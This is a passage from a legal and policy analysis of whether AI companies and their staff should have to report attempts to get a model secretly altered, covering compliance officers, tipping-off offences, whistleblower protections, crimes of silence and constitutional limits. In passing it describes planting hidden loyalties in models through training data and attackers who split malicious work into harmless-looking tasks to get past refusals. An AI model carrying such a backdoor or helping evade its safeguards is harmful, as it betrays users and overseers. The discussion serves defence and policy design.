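| Real cases among them | 1,000 | 200 |
| True reports | At most 1,000 | 120 |
| False reports | About 1 million | About 200 |
| Share of reports that are true | About 0.1% | About 38% |

In this example the staff make mistakes ten times as often as the software, but their reports are much more useful. Real cases are 10,000 times as common among the staff, because a foreign officer chooses engineers who can give him what he wants. The actual share of reports worth pursuing may be lower than 38%, and closer to the one in ten for suspicious contact reports from cleared contractors. Even at that rate, some 320 reports would include about 30 worth pursuing, and a small team could read all 320.

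The trigger therefore largely determines how many reports arrive. If the law required a report whenever software flagged a conversation, the authorities could receive millions a year. If it covered only approaches to staff, they might receive a few hundred. Those would include the offer in case 1 and the requests in cases 3 and 4, but not the customer in case 2. The law could cover him without the false alarms if it required a report only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and concluded that he was probably seeking help to cause mass harm. A company could then reduce its reports by employing fewer reviewers, so the law would also have to set a minimum level of review.

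## Telling the company, the authorities or the public

An engineer who refuses a foreign officer's bribe, as in case 1, could tell only her company's compliance officer. The compliance officer could then tell the board, the FBI, rival companies and eventually the newspapers. *Internal transparency* means making an approach known inside the company, and *external transparency* means making it known outside. Each audience can do something the others cannot, but telling each one also adds people who might warn the requester or bury the report.

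| Audience | What they can do about an approach | How they may leak or suppress it | Where they are most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Save the evidence, find out whom else the requester has contacted, report outside within hours | May give in to executives who want silence | Case 4 |
| Board and safety staff | Overrule or dismiss an executive, check the model for changes | Many people know, and directors may want to protect the share price | Case 4, if the chief executive controls the board |
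| Public authority | Identify the requester, connect reports, make arrests | Officials may warn a colleague or do nothing | Case 3 |
| Other companies and outside assessors | Recognise the requester, test a model for a hidden loyalty | Rivals may exploit a weakness, and the company may redact what assessors write | Case 4, because the chief executive influences what they see |
| The public | Vote, protest, press for new laws | Publicity alerts the requester and may harm an innocent person | Cases 1 and 2 |

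The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each person has a 2% chance of letting the secret slip, it will leak about 4% of the time among two people, 18% among ten and 64% among fifty. The 2% is invented, and some people are far more discreet than others, but a company still has good reason to tell one compliance officer before it tells the whole safety team.

### The nominated officer

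British law on money laundering separates telling the company from telling the state. Banks, law firms, casinos and other regulated businesses have a *nominated officer*, who receives colleagues' suspicions and decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency (NCA).

*Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 331* (2002) makes it a crime for a nominated officer not to tell the NCA "as soon as is practicable" once a colleague's report gives reasonable grounds to suspect laundering. The duty applies only if the information might help to identify the launderer or find the money. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the court must consider whether the officer followed approved guidance. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the Gambling Commission's *Duties and responsibilities under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*.

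Ordinary employees also commit an offence if they keep their suspicions to themselves. Prosecutors had rarely charged anyone with this offence by June 2021, according to a briefing by the law firm Kingsley Napley, *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021).

The guidance is meant to make nominated officers hard to overrule. ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, written for accountants, says they should be senior enough to enforce their decisions and able to report to the NCA "without reference to another person". The Gambling Commission's *Evaluation and determination by the nominated officer* says a casino must let its nominated officer see any relevant information it holds. If the nominated officer has a question for the customer, someone the customer already knows should preferably ask it, so that the customer is less likely to guess the reason.

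An AI company could use the same arrangement. The engineer in case 1 would need to know only one name, and she would not have to decide whether a generous consulting offer was an attempt at recruitment. The nominated officer would make that judgment, and might have heard about two similar offers that month. This would also reduce defensive reporting to the FBI, because a nervous employee could report every odd conversation internally instead. However, the officer would face prosecution for holding back a report that turned out to matter, and so would still be tempted to pass everything on.

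Each step also loses some reports. Suppose half of the engineers who receive an approach tell somebody at work, roughly the share of people in the European sports survey who told anyone at all. If 80% of those conversations reach the nominated officer, and the officer passes on 70% of them, the authority learns of only 28% of approaches. The 80% and 70% figures are invented, and the officer would be right to stop some reports because they were mistaken.

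The arrangement is weakest in case 4, where the chief executive asks an employee for a model with a hidden loyalty. He may have chosen the nominated officer and can probably dismiss them. Under British law, employees can meet their duty by reporting to a person authorised by the NCA instead of the nominated officer, as HMRC's *Economic Crime Supervision Handbook* explains. An AI law should give employees the same choice and require companies to tell them about it.

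### Tipping off

*Tipping off* means telling the subject of a report that the report exists. *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 333A* (2002) makes it a crime for people in regulated businesses to reveal that anyone has made a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. They also may not reveal that an investigation is under way or that the authorities are considering one. The maximum sentence is two years. The offence covers reports to a company's nominated officer as well as to the authorities, so secrecy applies as soon as an employee tells the company. Exceptions allow some disclosures within a business or between institutions.

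Section 333A came into force in December 2007, but the Court of Appeal first considered it in 2026, in *R v Osmond*. William Osmond, a solicitor, had handled a client's £4 million loan towards an £8 million house in London. On 7 June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office phoned him about it. Osmond called his client the next day and travelled to Malta, where the client lived, on 14 June. He also gave the investigator a backdated letter that he had forged. A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery, and he received a suspended sentence of nine months.

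Osmond argued that his call could not have harmed the wider investigation because it was already public. The court held that the enquiry into the house could count as a separate investigation, and that it did not matter that he had learned of it from the investigator rather than from his own work. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026), another law firm's briefing, concludes that professionals should assume any disclosure to a client carries a risk.

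The engineer in case 1 could break such a strict rule if she ended the conversation by telling the foreign officer that she must report him. Section 333A refers to reports already made, so she might not commit the offence if she told him before reporting. But HMRC describes the offence as covering people who reveal that they *intend* to report. An AI law could avoid the problem by letting anyone tell a requester that the duty exists, while forbidding them to say whether they have reported him.

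The law would also have to let companies refuse requests and ban customers. If a company closes the account of the customer in case 2, who asked about a pathogen, he will know that it noticed his question. As long as the company also closes accounts that it does not report, he will not know whether it told the police.

In case 3 the greater danger is that an official who reads the report will warn the senior official it accuses. Section 333A would not cover most such officials because it applies to people in regulated businesses, though Britain also has a broader offence of prejudicing a money-laundering investigation. An AI law would need to apply to everyone who received a report. It would also need an exception for an employee who believes the authority has suppressed her report and wants to tell a legislator. Without that exception, the rule could protect the requester.

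### What internal reporting achieves

The best evidence on internal reporting concerns ordinary corporate misconduct. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from staff at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

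*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies that used the system one standard deviation more than others (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

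These are correlations, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Internal reports may also keep regulators from finding out about violations. IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries, says firms benefit because staff who report internally are less likely to go to the authorities, so the firm avoids fines. Stubben and Welch found no association between use of internal reporting systems and reports to regulators, which is some evidence against this explanation.

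They also found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. This is discouraging for case 4, because a chief executive who answers to nobody is more likely to ask for a hidden loyalty, and his staff may be less likely to use the hotline.

Some hotlines do not work. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four enquiries about supposed misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, reports that one in five companies had an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced. Once he got through, most companies replied in good time. Companies that regulators had recently punished were more likely to discourage anonymity. A regulator could cheaply run the same test on AI companies and would learn more from it than from reading their policies.

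### The board and safety staff

Unlike a compliance officer, a board can usually dismiss the chief executive. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires quarterly updates to directors, but these could come too late if the chief executive had already approached another employee. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that the board, rather than management, run the internal reporting channel and that the company send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. They add that, ideally, staff could also use the channel to report directly to the board.

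Directors have their own reasons to stay silent. If the company reported a senior official in case 3, it could lose its government contracts, and any director who owns shares would lose money too. A committee of independent directors with its own lawyer would be less exposed to this conflict of interest, though it would still depend on the company's staff to investigate.

Safety staff who know what the foreign officer wanted can protect the model by checking who has recently changed that part of the training data and whether anyone else has access to it. But one of them may already be working for the officer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in its February 2026 risk report that its security was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders. A company that suspects a spy should therefore tell only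 the few people who need to investigate, preferably not anyone on the team the officer was trying to recruit from.

Delaney and colleagues also suggest that each developer report whether it trains staff to recognise coercion and has a confidential channel for employees who believe somebody is targeting them. Developers would give regulators this information in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help a malicious insider. Regulators could then see whether a company was ready for case 1 without learning whether it had happened.

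### Protection for staff who go to the authorities

Unlike a company, an authority can identify an anonymous customer or arrest a foreign officer. But an employee who goes to one without her company's approval takes a risk, and American law protects her only partly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a commentary by two whistleblower lawyers, credits SB 53 with prohibiting confidentiality agreements that would stop staff from speaking, but objects that the law does not expressly let them recover compensation for lost income or distress. It also calls the law's threshold for catastrophic risk "prohibitively high".

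Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when a court would not enforce them. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between losing their vested shares and promising never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published before SB 53 passed, points out that companies could still use broad confidentiality agreements in most places.

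Trade secrets are another obstacle. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The engineer in case 1 probably qualifies, since secretly altering a model for a foreign service would involve several crimes. The employee in case 4 may not, because asking for a hidden loyalty may break no law. A statute that required reports of approaches would need to extend this immunity to those reports. The immunity should cover only confidential reports to the listed recipients. Otherwise, as LawAI warns about broad whistleblower laws, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff.

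The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report, inside or outside the company, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could allow somebody to steal the technology. Whistleblowers who won a retaliation case could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, and the act would override confidentiality and arbitration agreements. The bill had not become law by January 2026, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

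The bill would cover case 1 if the company ignored the engineer's warning, since that would be a failure to respond to a danger. It would less clearly protect an employee in case 4 who reported a request she had already refused, because an employer could argue that the danger ended when she said no.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives stronger procedural rights. The body that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, and employees may go to an authority without telling their employer. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that act, and this protection is due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for AI. But the directive protects reports of actual or likely breaches of EU law, and a refused request may not count as one. It also does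 not override the rules on classified information.

Some of the largest risks for employees who report are losing their visas and their company shares. Many AI researchers in the United States depend on an employer for their visas. Ganz and Koch propose letting those who report stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. They also cite self-reported figures showing that shares make up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, so a law that restored only lost salary could leave out about half of the loss.

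A duty to report could strengthen an employee's position even without these reforms. American courts commonly bar employers from firing people for reasons that contradict a clearly established public policy, but LawAI notes that employees often cannot predict how a court will apply the rule. A statute requiring the engineer to report would make the policy much clearer.

### Warning other companies

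AI companies already publish accounts of people who misuse their products. OpenAI has done so since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In that month's report, it described Russian-speaking criminals who, after ChatGPT refused their plainly malicious requests, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could combine. This is close to a public report of a refused approach, and other companies can learn from it what requesters try after a refusal. OpenAI's *Security* news page also lists a September 2026 report on a campaign of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

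Anthropic published a similar report in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic closed their accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities before it published anything.

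The companies choose which cases to publish, and their reports mainly concern customers' accounts. These reports can help with case 2, but they are poorly suited to describing an offer to an engineer or a request from an official. They also usually appear after an investigation, by which time the requester may have tried several other companies.

Private exchange between companies can be faster. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Confidentiality encourages companies to admit weaknesses to one another, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how often they do. A small protein-design company or foreign developer outside the forum might not receive any of this information.

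The US Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosures to the government, but it allows a provider to give account records to anyone outside government. An AI company might therefore be free to send a competitor the name and payment details of the customer in case 2, though not the text of his question. State and foreign privacy laws may still forbid this. A competitor that received only a name would have to take the accusation on trust, and an innocent biologist could lose access to several services without knowing why. If companies share names, they should record their reasons, set an expiry date and let people appeal once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation.

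Companies have other reasons to hesitate. If a rival learns that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a company's engineers, it could use the news to win that company's customers. Competitors who exchange information about customers may also attract antitrust scrutiny. An authority could reduce both problems by passing on the method and the requester's known aliases without naming the company that made the report.

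### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026 a few outsiders have worked inside the largest AI companies. Anthropic has given a team from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). A month later OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

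OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The companies also keep some control over what the public reads:

| Assessor and company | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the assessor can still disclose |
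|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, under the terms of METR's November reports | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions or a refusal to attest limited its conclusions |

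Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes those for Apollo. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

METR's first results show the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. But METR could still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that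 the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These assessors study models rather than requests. Suppose the engineer in case 1 mentioned the foreign officer's offer to somebody from Apollo. Apollo could not publish what she said unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, and a conversation over dinner leaves none. This restriction protects employees from having their private remarks published. It would be harmful in case 4, because the company, and so perhaps the chief executive, would decide whether to confirm the employee's story.

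Assessors could be more useful after a report. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR examine checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and other records from its largest reinforcement-learning run. An assessor who knew that someone had asked for a hidden loyalty could look for one in that material. A future agreement could require the company to tell its assessors about any approach involving a model they were examining. It could also let the assessors report the approach to an authority if the board did nothing.

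Under its current pilot arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. An assessor who found signs of a hidden loyalty could therefore tell directors even if the company kept the evidence out of the public report. However, the pilot lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

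### Making an approach public

Publicity is most useful when the requester is powerful. A senior official who asks for a hidden loyalty, as in case 3, may be able to silence an agency or frighten a board, but he cannot easily silence a newspaper. A requester who expects his request to be made public may decide not to ask. Public accounts also help other people recognise an approach.

The danger is greatest in cases 1 and 2. A foreign officer who reads about his offer can leave the country before the FBI finds him, and he will know who reported him. The customer who asked about a pathogen can destroy his equipment. If the engineer misunderstood an ordinary consultant, a newspaper story may ruin the consultant's career, and a later correction will reach fewer readers.

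A public announcement may also draw more approaches to the company. Suppose it announces that a foreign intelligence service offered one of its engineers $2 million to alter a model. Other services would learn that its models are worth altering, that its staff can reach the relevant code, and that $2 million was not enough. Other engineers might wonder whether they would have refused. An announcement that the company had turned away an official could also attract customers who value its independence, so some companies might exaggerate minor approaches to look principled.

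Publishing information later and in aggregate can reduce these problems. An authority could publish one yearly figure for the whole industry instead of a separate total for each company, with a short account of the methods requesters used. It could give more detail only after an investigation had ended, and name individuals only after prosecutors had charged them. Canada's Bill C-34 would similarly keep the circumstances of each call to the police out of public view.

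A fixed delay would work badly in case 3 if the official used it to bury the report. The EU directive protects people who go public when an authority has failed to act in time, or when they have reasonable grounds to fear that it is colluding with the wrongdoer. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure in urgent or persistently neglected cases, but they do not recommend such protection for American law because it would be unprecedented there. An American employee whose report disappeared would therefore do better to try Congress, another agency or a court before calling a journalist. If secrecy law covered the official's request, even those routes might be unsafe unless the reporting statute expressly allowed them.

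## How far the law can compel a report

A law that protected the engineer in case 1 for reporting the foreign officer would probably also punish her for keeping quiet. Legal systems seldom punish silence. In 1822 John Marshall, the US chief justice, wrote that a law punishing every failure to report an offence would be "too harsh for man". In 1967 England abolished its general crime of hiding a felony. But Britain and Germany still punish people who fail to report certain serious crimes, and the United States has an old statute that appears to do the same.

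### Crimes of silence

| | Misprision of felony (US) | Section 38B, Terrorism Act 2000 (UK) | Section 138, Criminal Code (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | That somebody has committed a federal felony | Information that might materially help to prevent terrorism or catch those involved | Credible information about a listed crime that somebody can still prevent |
| Is silence alone enough? | No, the person must also conceal the felony | Yes | Yes |
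| Whom to tell | A judge, or a civil or military authority | The police or, in Northern Ireland, the police or armed forces | The authorities or, for most listed crimes, the person threatened |
| Defences and exemptions | None in the statute, though the privilege against self-incrimination may apply | A reasonable excuse, which the defendant must prove | Clergy; anyone who prevents the crime another way; in many cases relatives, lawyers and doctors who tried to stop it |
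| Maximum sentence | Three years | Ten years | Five years |

Misprision of felony dates from 1790, according to Perkins Coie's *9th Circuit Clarifies Elements of Misprision of Felony*. The Ninth Circuit's *Misprision of Felony*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, requires prosecutors to prove an act of concealment. Lying to the police can count as concealment. In a 1984 judgment available on Justia, the Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction of a man who had given the authorities a truthful but incomplete account. *First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand* (2008) describes a case in which another appeals court did not insist on concealment, but that defendant had already pleaded guilty.

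The crime can apply to technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of misprision and obstruction over a 2016 hack. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000, and they had signed agreements falsely stating that they took no data. By the same logic, an AI company might be guilty if it deleted the messages from the foreign officer in case 1, but would not be if it merely ignored him. Prosecutors would also have to show that he had already committed a felony, perhaps by working as an undeclared foreign agent, and that the company knew it.

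Under section 38B of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, withholding information about terrorism can be an offence even without an act of concealment. Parliament added the section in December 2001 and raised the maximum sentence from five years to ten in 2019. The best-known defendants have been relatives of attackers. Sabeel Ahmed, whose brother drove a burning car into Glasgow Airport in 2007, received an 18-month sentence after pleading guilty to withholding information. In 2004 a jury acquitted Tahira Tabassum, whose husband had tried to bomb a bar in Tel Aviv.

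The section already applies to some people at AI companies. If a reviewer in London read the pathogen question in case 2 and believed the customer was planning a terrorist attack, she would have to tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. She would not have to tell them about a foreign officer who wanted a model altered, unless she thought he meant to use it for terrorism.

A German case comes much closer to a refused approach. In October 2008 a man in Berlin asked his brother to help him rob a clothes shop. The brother refused. At about 7 p.m. on the day of the robbery, the brother attended a meeting where a shop employee described the safe and the alarms, and he refused again. Two hours later the planner recruited somebody else, and by about 10 p.m. the robbers had taken about €40,000. A court sentenced the brother to ten months in prison for failing to report the plan, and the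 BGH (2010), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, upheld the conviction. Police had found his DNA at the scene and two others said he had helped with the planning, but the judges gave him the benefit of the doubt and accepted that he had refused.

Section 138 covers only listed crimes. In the English translation published by juris, a German legal database, the list includes murder, robbery, treason and several offences that endanger the public. A reviewer who had credible information that the customer in case 2 planned to kill people would have to report him. The list omits computer sabotage and working as an agent for a foreign intelligence service, so an engineer in Munich who turned down the officer in case 1 would probably have no duty to report the approach. A hidden loyalty would not trigger the duty by itself either, though a plan to use one in a violent coup might.

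In 2021 the petitions committee of Germany's parliament rejected a request to add more crimes to section 138 (Bundestag, 2021). It reasoned that criminal law normally prohibits certain acts, whereas section 138 limits people's freedom to do nothing. Lawmakers had earlier dropped a plan to include child sexual abuse after experts, youth workers and victims' groups opposed it, partly because they doubted it would protect children better.

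The committee also declined to add bribe-taking and abuses of office, because outsiders can rarely recognise these crimes in advance. That objection is weaker in case 3, where a senior official asks a chief executive for a model with a hidden loyalty and tells her his plan.

Investigators learned that Sullivan, Ahmed and the Berlin brother had kept silent while looking into a crime that had already taken place. If an officer approaches an engineer and nothing follows, investigators may never have a reason to question the engineer. German judges can also waive the penalty if nobody attempts the crime. The threat of prison may therefore do little to make people report approaches that come to nothing, even where the law clearly requires a report.

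### Searching on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and its agents, but not by private parties, as the Tenth Circuit (2016) explained in *United States v. Ackerman*. An AI company that scans conversations for its own reasons therefore needs no warrant. But if a statute ordered the company to scan them, a court might treat it as the government's agent. The Supreme Court treated railways as government agents in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), when federal rules required them to test staff for drugs and alcohol after accidents.

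The court upheld those tests because railway safety justified them. Congress would find it much harder to justify making companies search every customer's conversations for evidence of crime. If judges found such searches unconstitutional, they could exclude what a company found, and a guilty customer might go free.

Requiring reports without requiring searches avoids most of this risk. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions. Defendants have argued that the duty to report child abuse images makes an online provider a government agent, even though it requires no searching. The Fourth Circuit federal appeals court rejected this argument in *United States v. Richardson* (2010), which concerned scanning by the email provider AOL.

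*Ackerman* raises a separate problem because the decision depended on what the recipient of a report did. AOL's filter flagged one image attached to Walter Ackerman's email. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, the nonprofit that runs the child-abuse tipline, where an analyst opened the message and all its attachments. The court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and had searched more of the email than AOL had, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Ackerman*.

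Ackerman gained little from this. The trial court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the email after AOL closed his account, and that prosecutors could use the evidence even if NCMEC's search was unlawful. He lost a second appeal in 2020. But a future defendant might do better, so lawmakers could not avoid the Fourth Amendment simply by directing reports to a nonprofit with official powers.

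The recipient runs the least legal risk if it reads only what a company employee has already read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone there opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but the ruling is still a good reason to have a trained reviewer read a flagged conversation before the company reports it, which would also reduce false alarms.

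### People who would have to accuse themselves

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give the government testimony that could incriminate them. Companies do not have this privilege, so an AI company could not use it to avoid reporting an approach. An engineer who refused a bribe would seldom need it, but she might if she had accepted $500 for an internal document before realising who the buyer was.

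The Supreme Court has treated compulsory reports differently depending on who must make them. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register and pay a gambling tax, because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. That law applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime. A duty to report approaches would look more like the traffic law if it covered everyone at an AI company who receives one, and more like the gambling tax if it covered only people who have accepted a bribe.

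It is unsettled whether people can be convicted of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony and not reporting it, when the report would have incriminated them. Katz Justice's *Criminal penalties for not reporting a felony that one has concealed*, a defence lawyer's article, argues that courts should not convict them if reporting would have meant giving up their Fifth Amendment rights over that felony.

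German judges are less willing to accept fear of suspicion as an excuse. The Berlin brother could not excuse his silence by arguing that the police might have taken him for an accomplice. German courts do not also punish a proven accomplice for failing to report, but they can punish someone who is only suspected of being one. Before 2010, they had acquitted such suspects because they might have been accomplices and therefore exempt.

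Critics said the change put people with guilty secrets in an impossible position. Heghmanns (2010), in *Nichtanzeige geplanter Straftaten und Beteiligung*, a commentary on the judgment, replies that German law already puts pressure on accomplices to stop the crime, since doing so voluntarily can spare them punishment. They can do this by reporting it in time. Reporting would not help everyone, since an adviser might be unable to undo his contribution once the robbers had built his tip into their plan. Heghmanns accepts this because the listed crimes are so serious and because the privilege against self-incrimination has other limits. For example, a drunk driver in Germany must wait at the scene of an accident even though the police may smell the alcohol.

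He also criticises the judges for overlooking the word "learns" in the German text. A person who devises a plan does not learn of it, so in his view section 138 cannot apply to the instigator. This would matter in case 4, where the chief executive asks an employee for a hidden loyalty. If an AI law copied that wording and gave only the chief executive the duty to report, it might bind nobody.

American lawmakers have a way to compel a report even from a compromised engineer. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government can require testimony if it promises not to use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. A reporting statute could make that promise to individuals in advance. The promise would make it harder for prosecutors to convict an engineer who had sold the officer a document, but the engineer's report might help them catch the officer.

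### Making companies speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Exporters invoked the amendment against the antiboycott rules, which prohibited Briggs & Stratton from answering questionnaires from Arab countries about its dealings with Israel. In *Briggs & Stratton v. Baldrige* (1984), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the rules.

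The judgment is weaker support for a reporting duty than it first appears, because the companies were mainly asking to speak to their customers, whereas a firm that objected to reporting an approach would be asking to withhold information from the government. Still, the duty to report boycott requests survived the litigation and remains in force.

A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content, and the state was to publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on politically contentious subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

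A company expresses no such view when it confidentially reports that a named person asked an engineer on a particular date to secretly change a model. Banks report comparable facts about their customers every day. The duty would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it made a company decide whether a lawful government request amounted to "mass surveillance", a question on which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed. An official form could reduce that risk by requiring the requester's words but not the company's opinion of them.

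*X Corp.* is a greater threat to the second position, under which companies keep their discretion but publish their rules. If Congress copied section 58 of Canada's Bill C-34, chatbot companies would have to publish their criteria for calling the police. An American court might find criteria for death threats less contentious than a definition of hate speech, but a company could plausibly argue otherwise.

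Rules against tipping off raise the opposite problem, because they forbid speech rather than compel it. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), a reporter who had testified to a Florida grand jury wanted to write about what he knew. The Supreme Court held that the state could not forbid him to reveal his own testimony after the grand jury's work had ended. An engineer who had reported an approach made to her could make a similar argument against a permanent ban on describing it. A ban that ended with the investigation would be easier to defend.

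### Canada's Charter

Canadian courts would test a reporting duty against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In a statement tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October 2026, the justice minister set out the main rights that Bill C-34 affects. Freedom of expression covers almost any attempt to convey meaning except violence and threats of violence. It would therefore protect a customer who asked a chatbot a technical question about a pathogen, but might not protect one who typed a threat. Parliament can limit this right if it can justify the limit in a free and democratic society.

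The Charter also protects a reasonable expectation of privacy. A law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. This protection can cover small pieces of information. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed judicial authorisation to obtain suspected fraudsters' IP addresses from a payment company. A compulsory report that identified an account but left out the conversation could still be open to challenge.

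Canada's Bill C-34 reduces the risk by not requiring operators to search for harmful content, except that regulations may require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. The bill also directs the new Digital Safety Commission to consider privacy and free expression when it writes guidelines, including those on calling the police.

An opinion article in the Epoch Times warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push AI companies to do more than the law requires. But a company would not be fined just for ignoring the advisory guidelines on calling the police.

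Because prison takes away a person's liberty, a law that jailed people for not reporting would also have to avoid being overbroad, meaning that it could not cover conduct unrelated to its purpose. A Canadian law that could jail an engineer for failing to report any odd question from a foreigner would be hard to defend on that test.

### Data protection in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for giving the police a user's messages. It may disclose them to protect somebody's life or to meet a legal obligation. It may also rely on its own "legitimate interests" if the user's rights do not outweigh them. Under the regulation's preamble, reporting possible crimes in individual cases is such an interest.

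The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that sharing information with the police could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private company like Meta, because the sharing was unrelated to the company's business. A legal obligation could still justify it. The case concerned Meta's large-scale collection of data, so a company reporting one alarming conversation might still persuade a court that the preamble applied. But the ruling gives European companies a reason to prefer a mandate, since a report required by law would be easier to justify legally than a voluntary one.

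The obligation must come from EU or member state law. An American statute that required a company to report a customer in France would not be enough. The company would need another basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for sending the data outside the EU.

The regulation also creates a risk of tipping off the person reported. It lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the customer in case 2 could use this right to find out whether the company had reported him. Lawmakers may restrict this right in order to protect criminal investigations, so a European reporting duty should include such a restriction.

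The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send. It is unclear how far this protects conversations with a chatbot, for the same reason it is unclear whether a chatbot company is a hosting service.

### Staff who are approached and users who are watched

Most of these objections are weak when an employee reports what somebody said to her. The officer in case 1 chose to confide in the engineer. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that the person he confides in will keep his secret.

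| Objection | Staff report an approach made to them | Company reports a chat its reviewers have read | Law orders the company to monitor all chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search (US and Canada) | Very weak | Moderate, especially if the recipient reads more than the reviewers did | Strong |
| Self-incrimination | Applies if the employee has also done something wrong | Very weak, since the company has no privilege in the US | Very weak |
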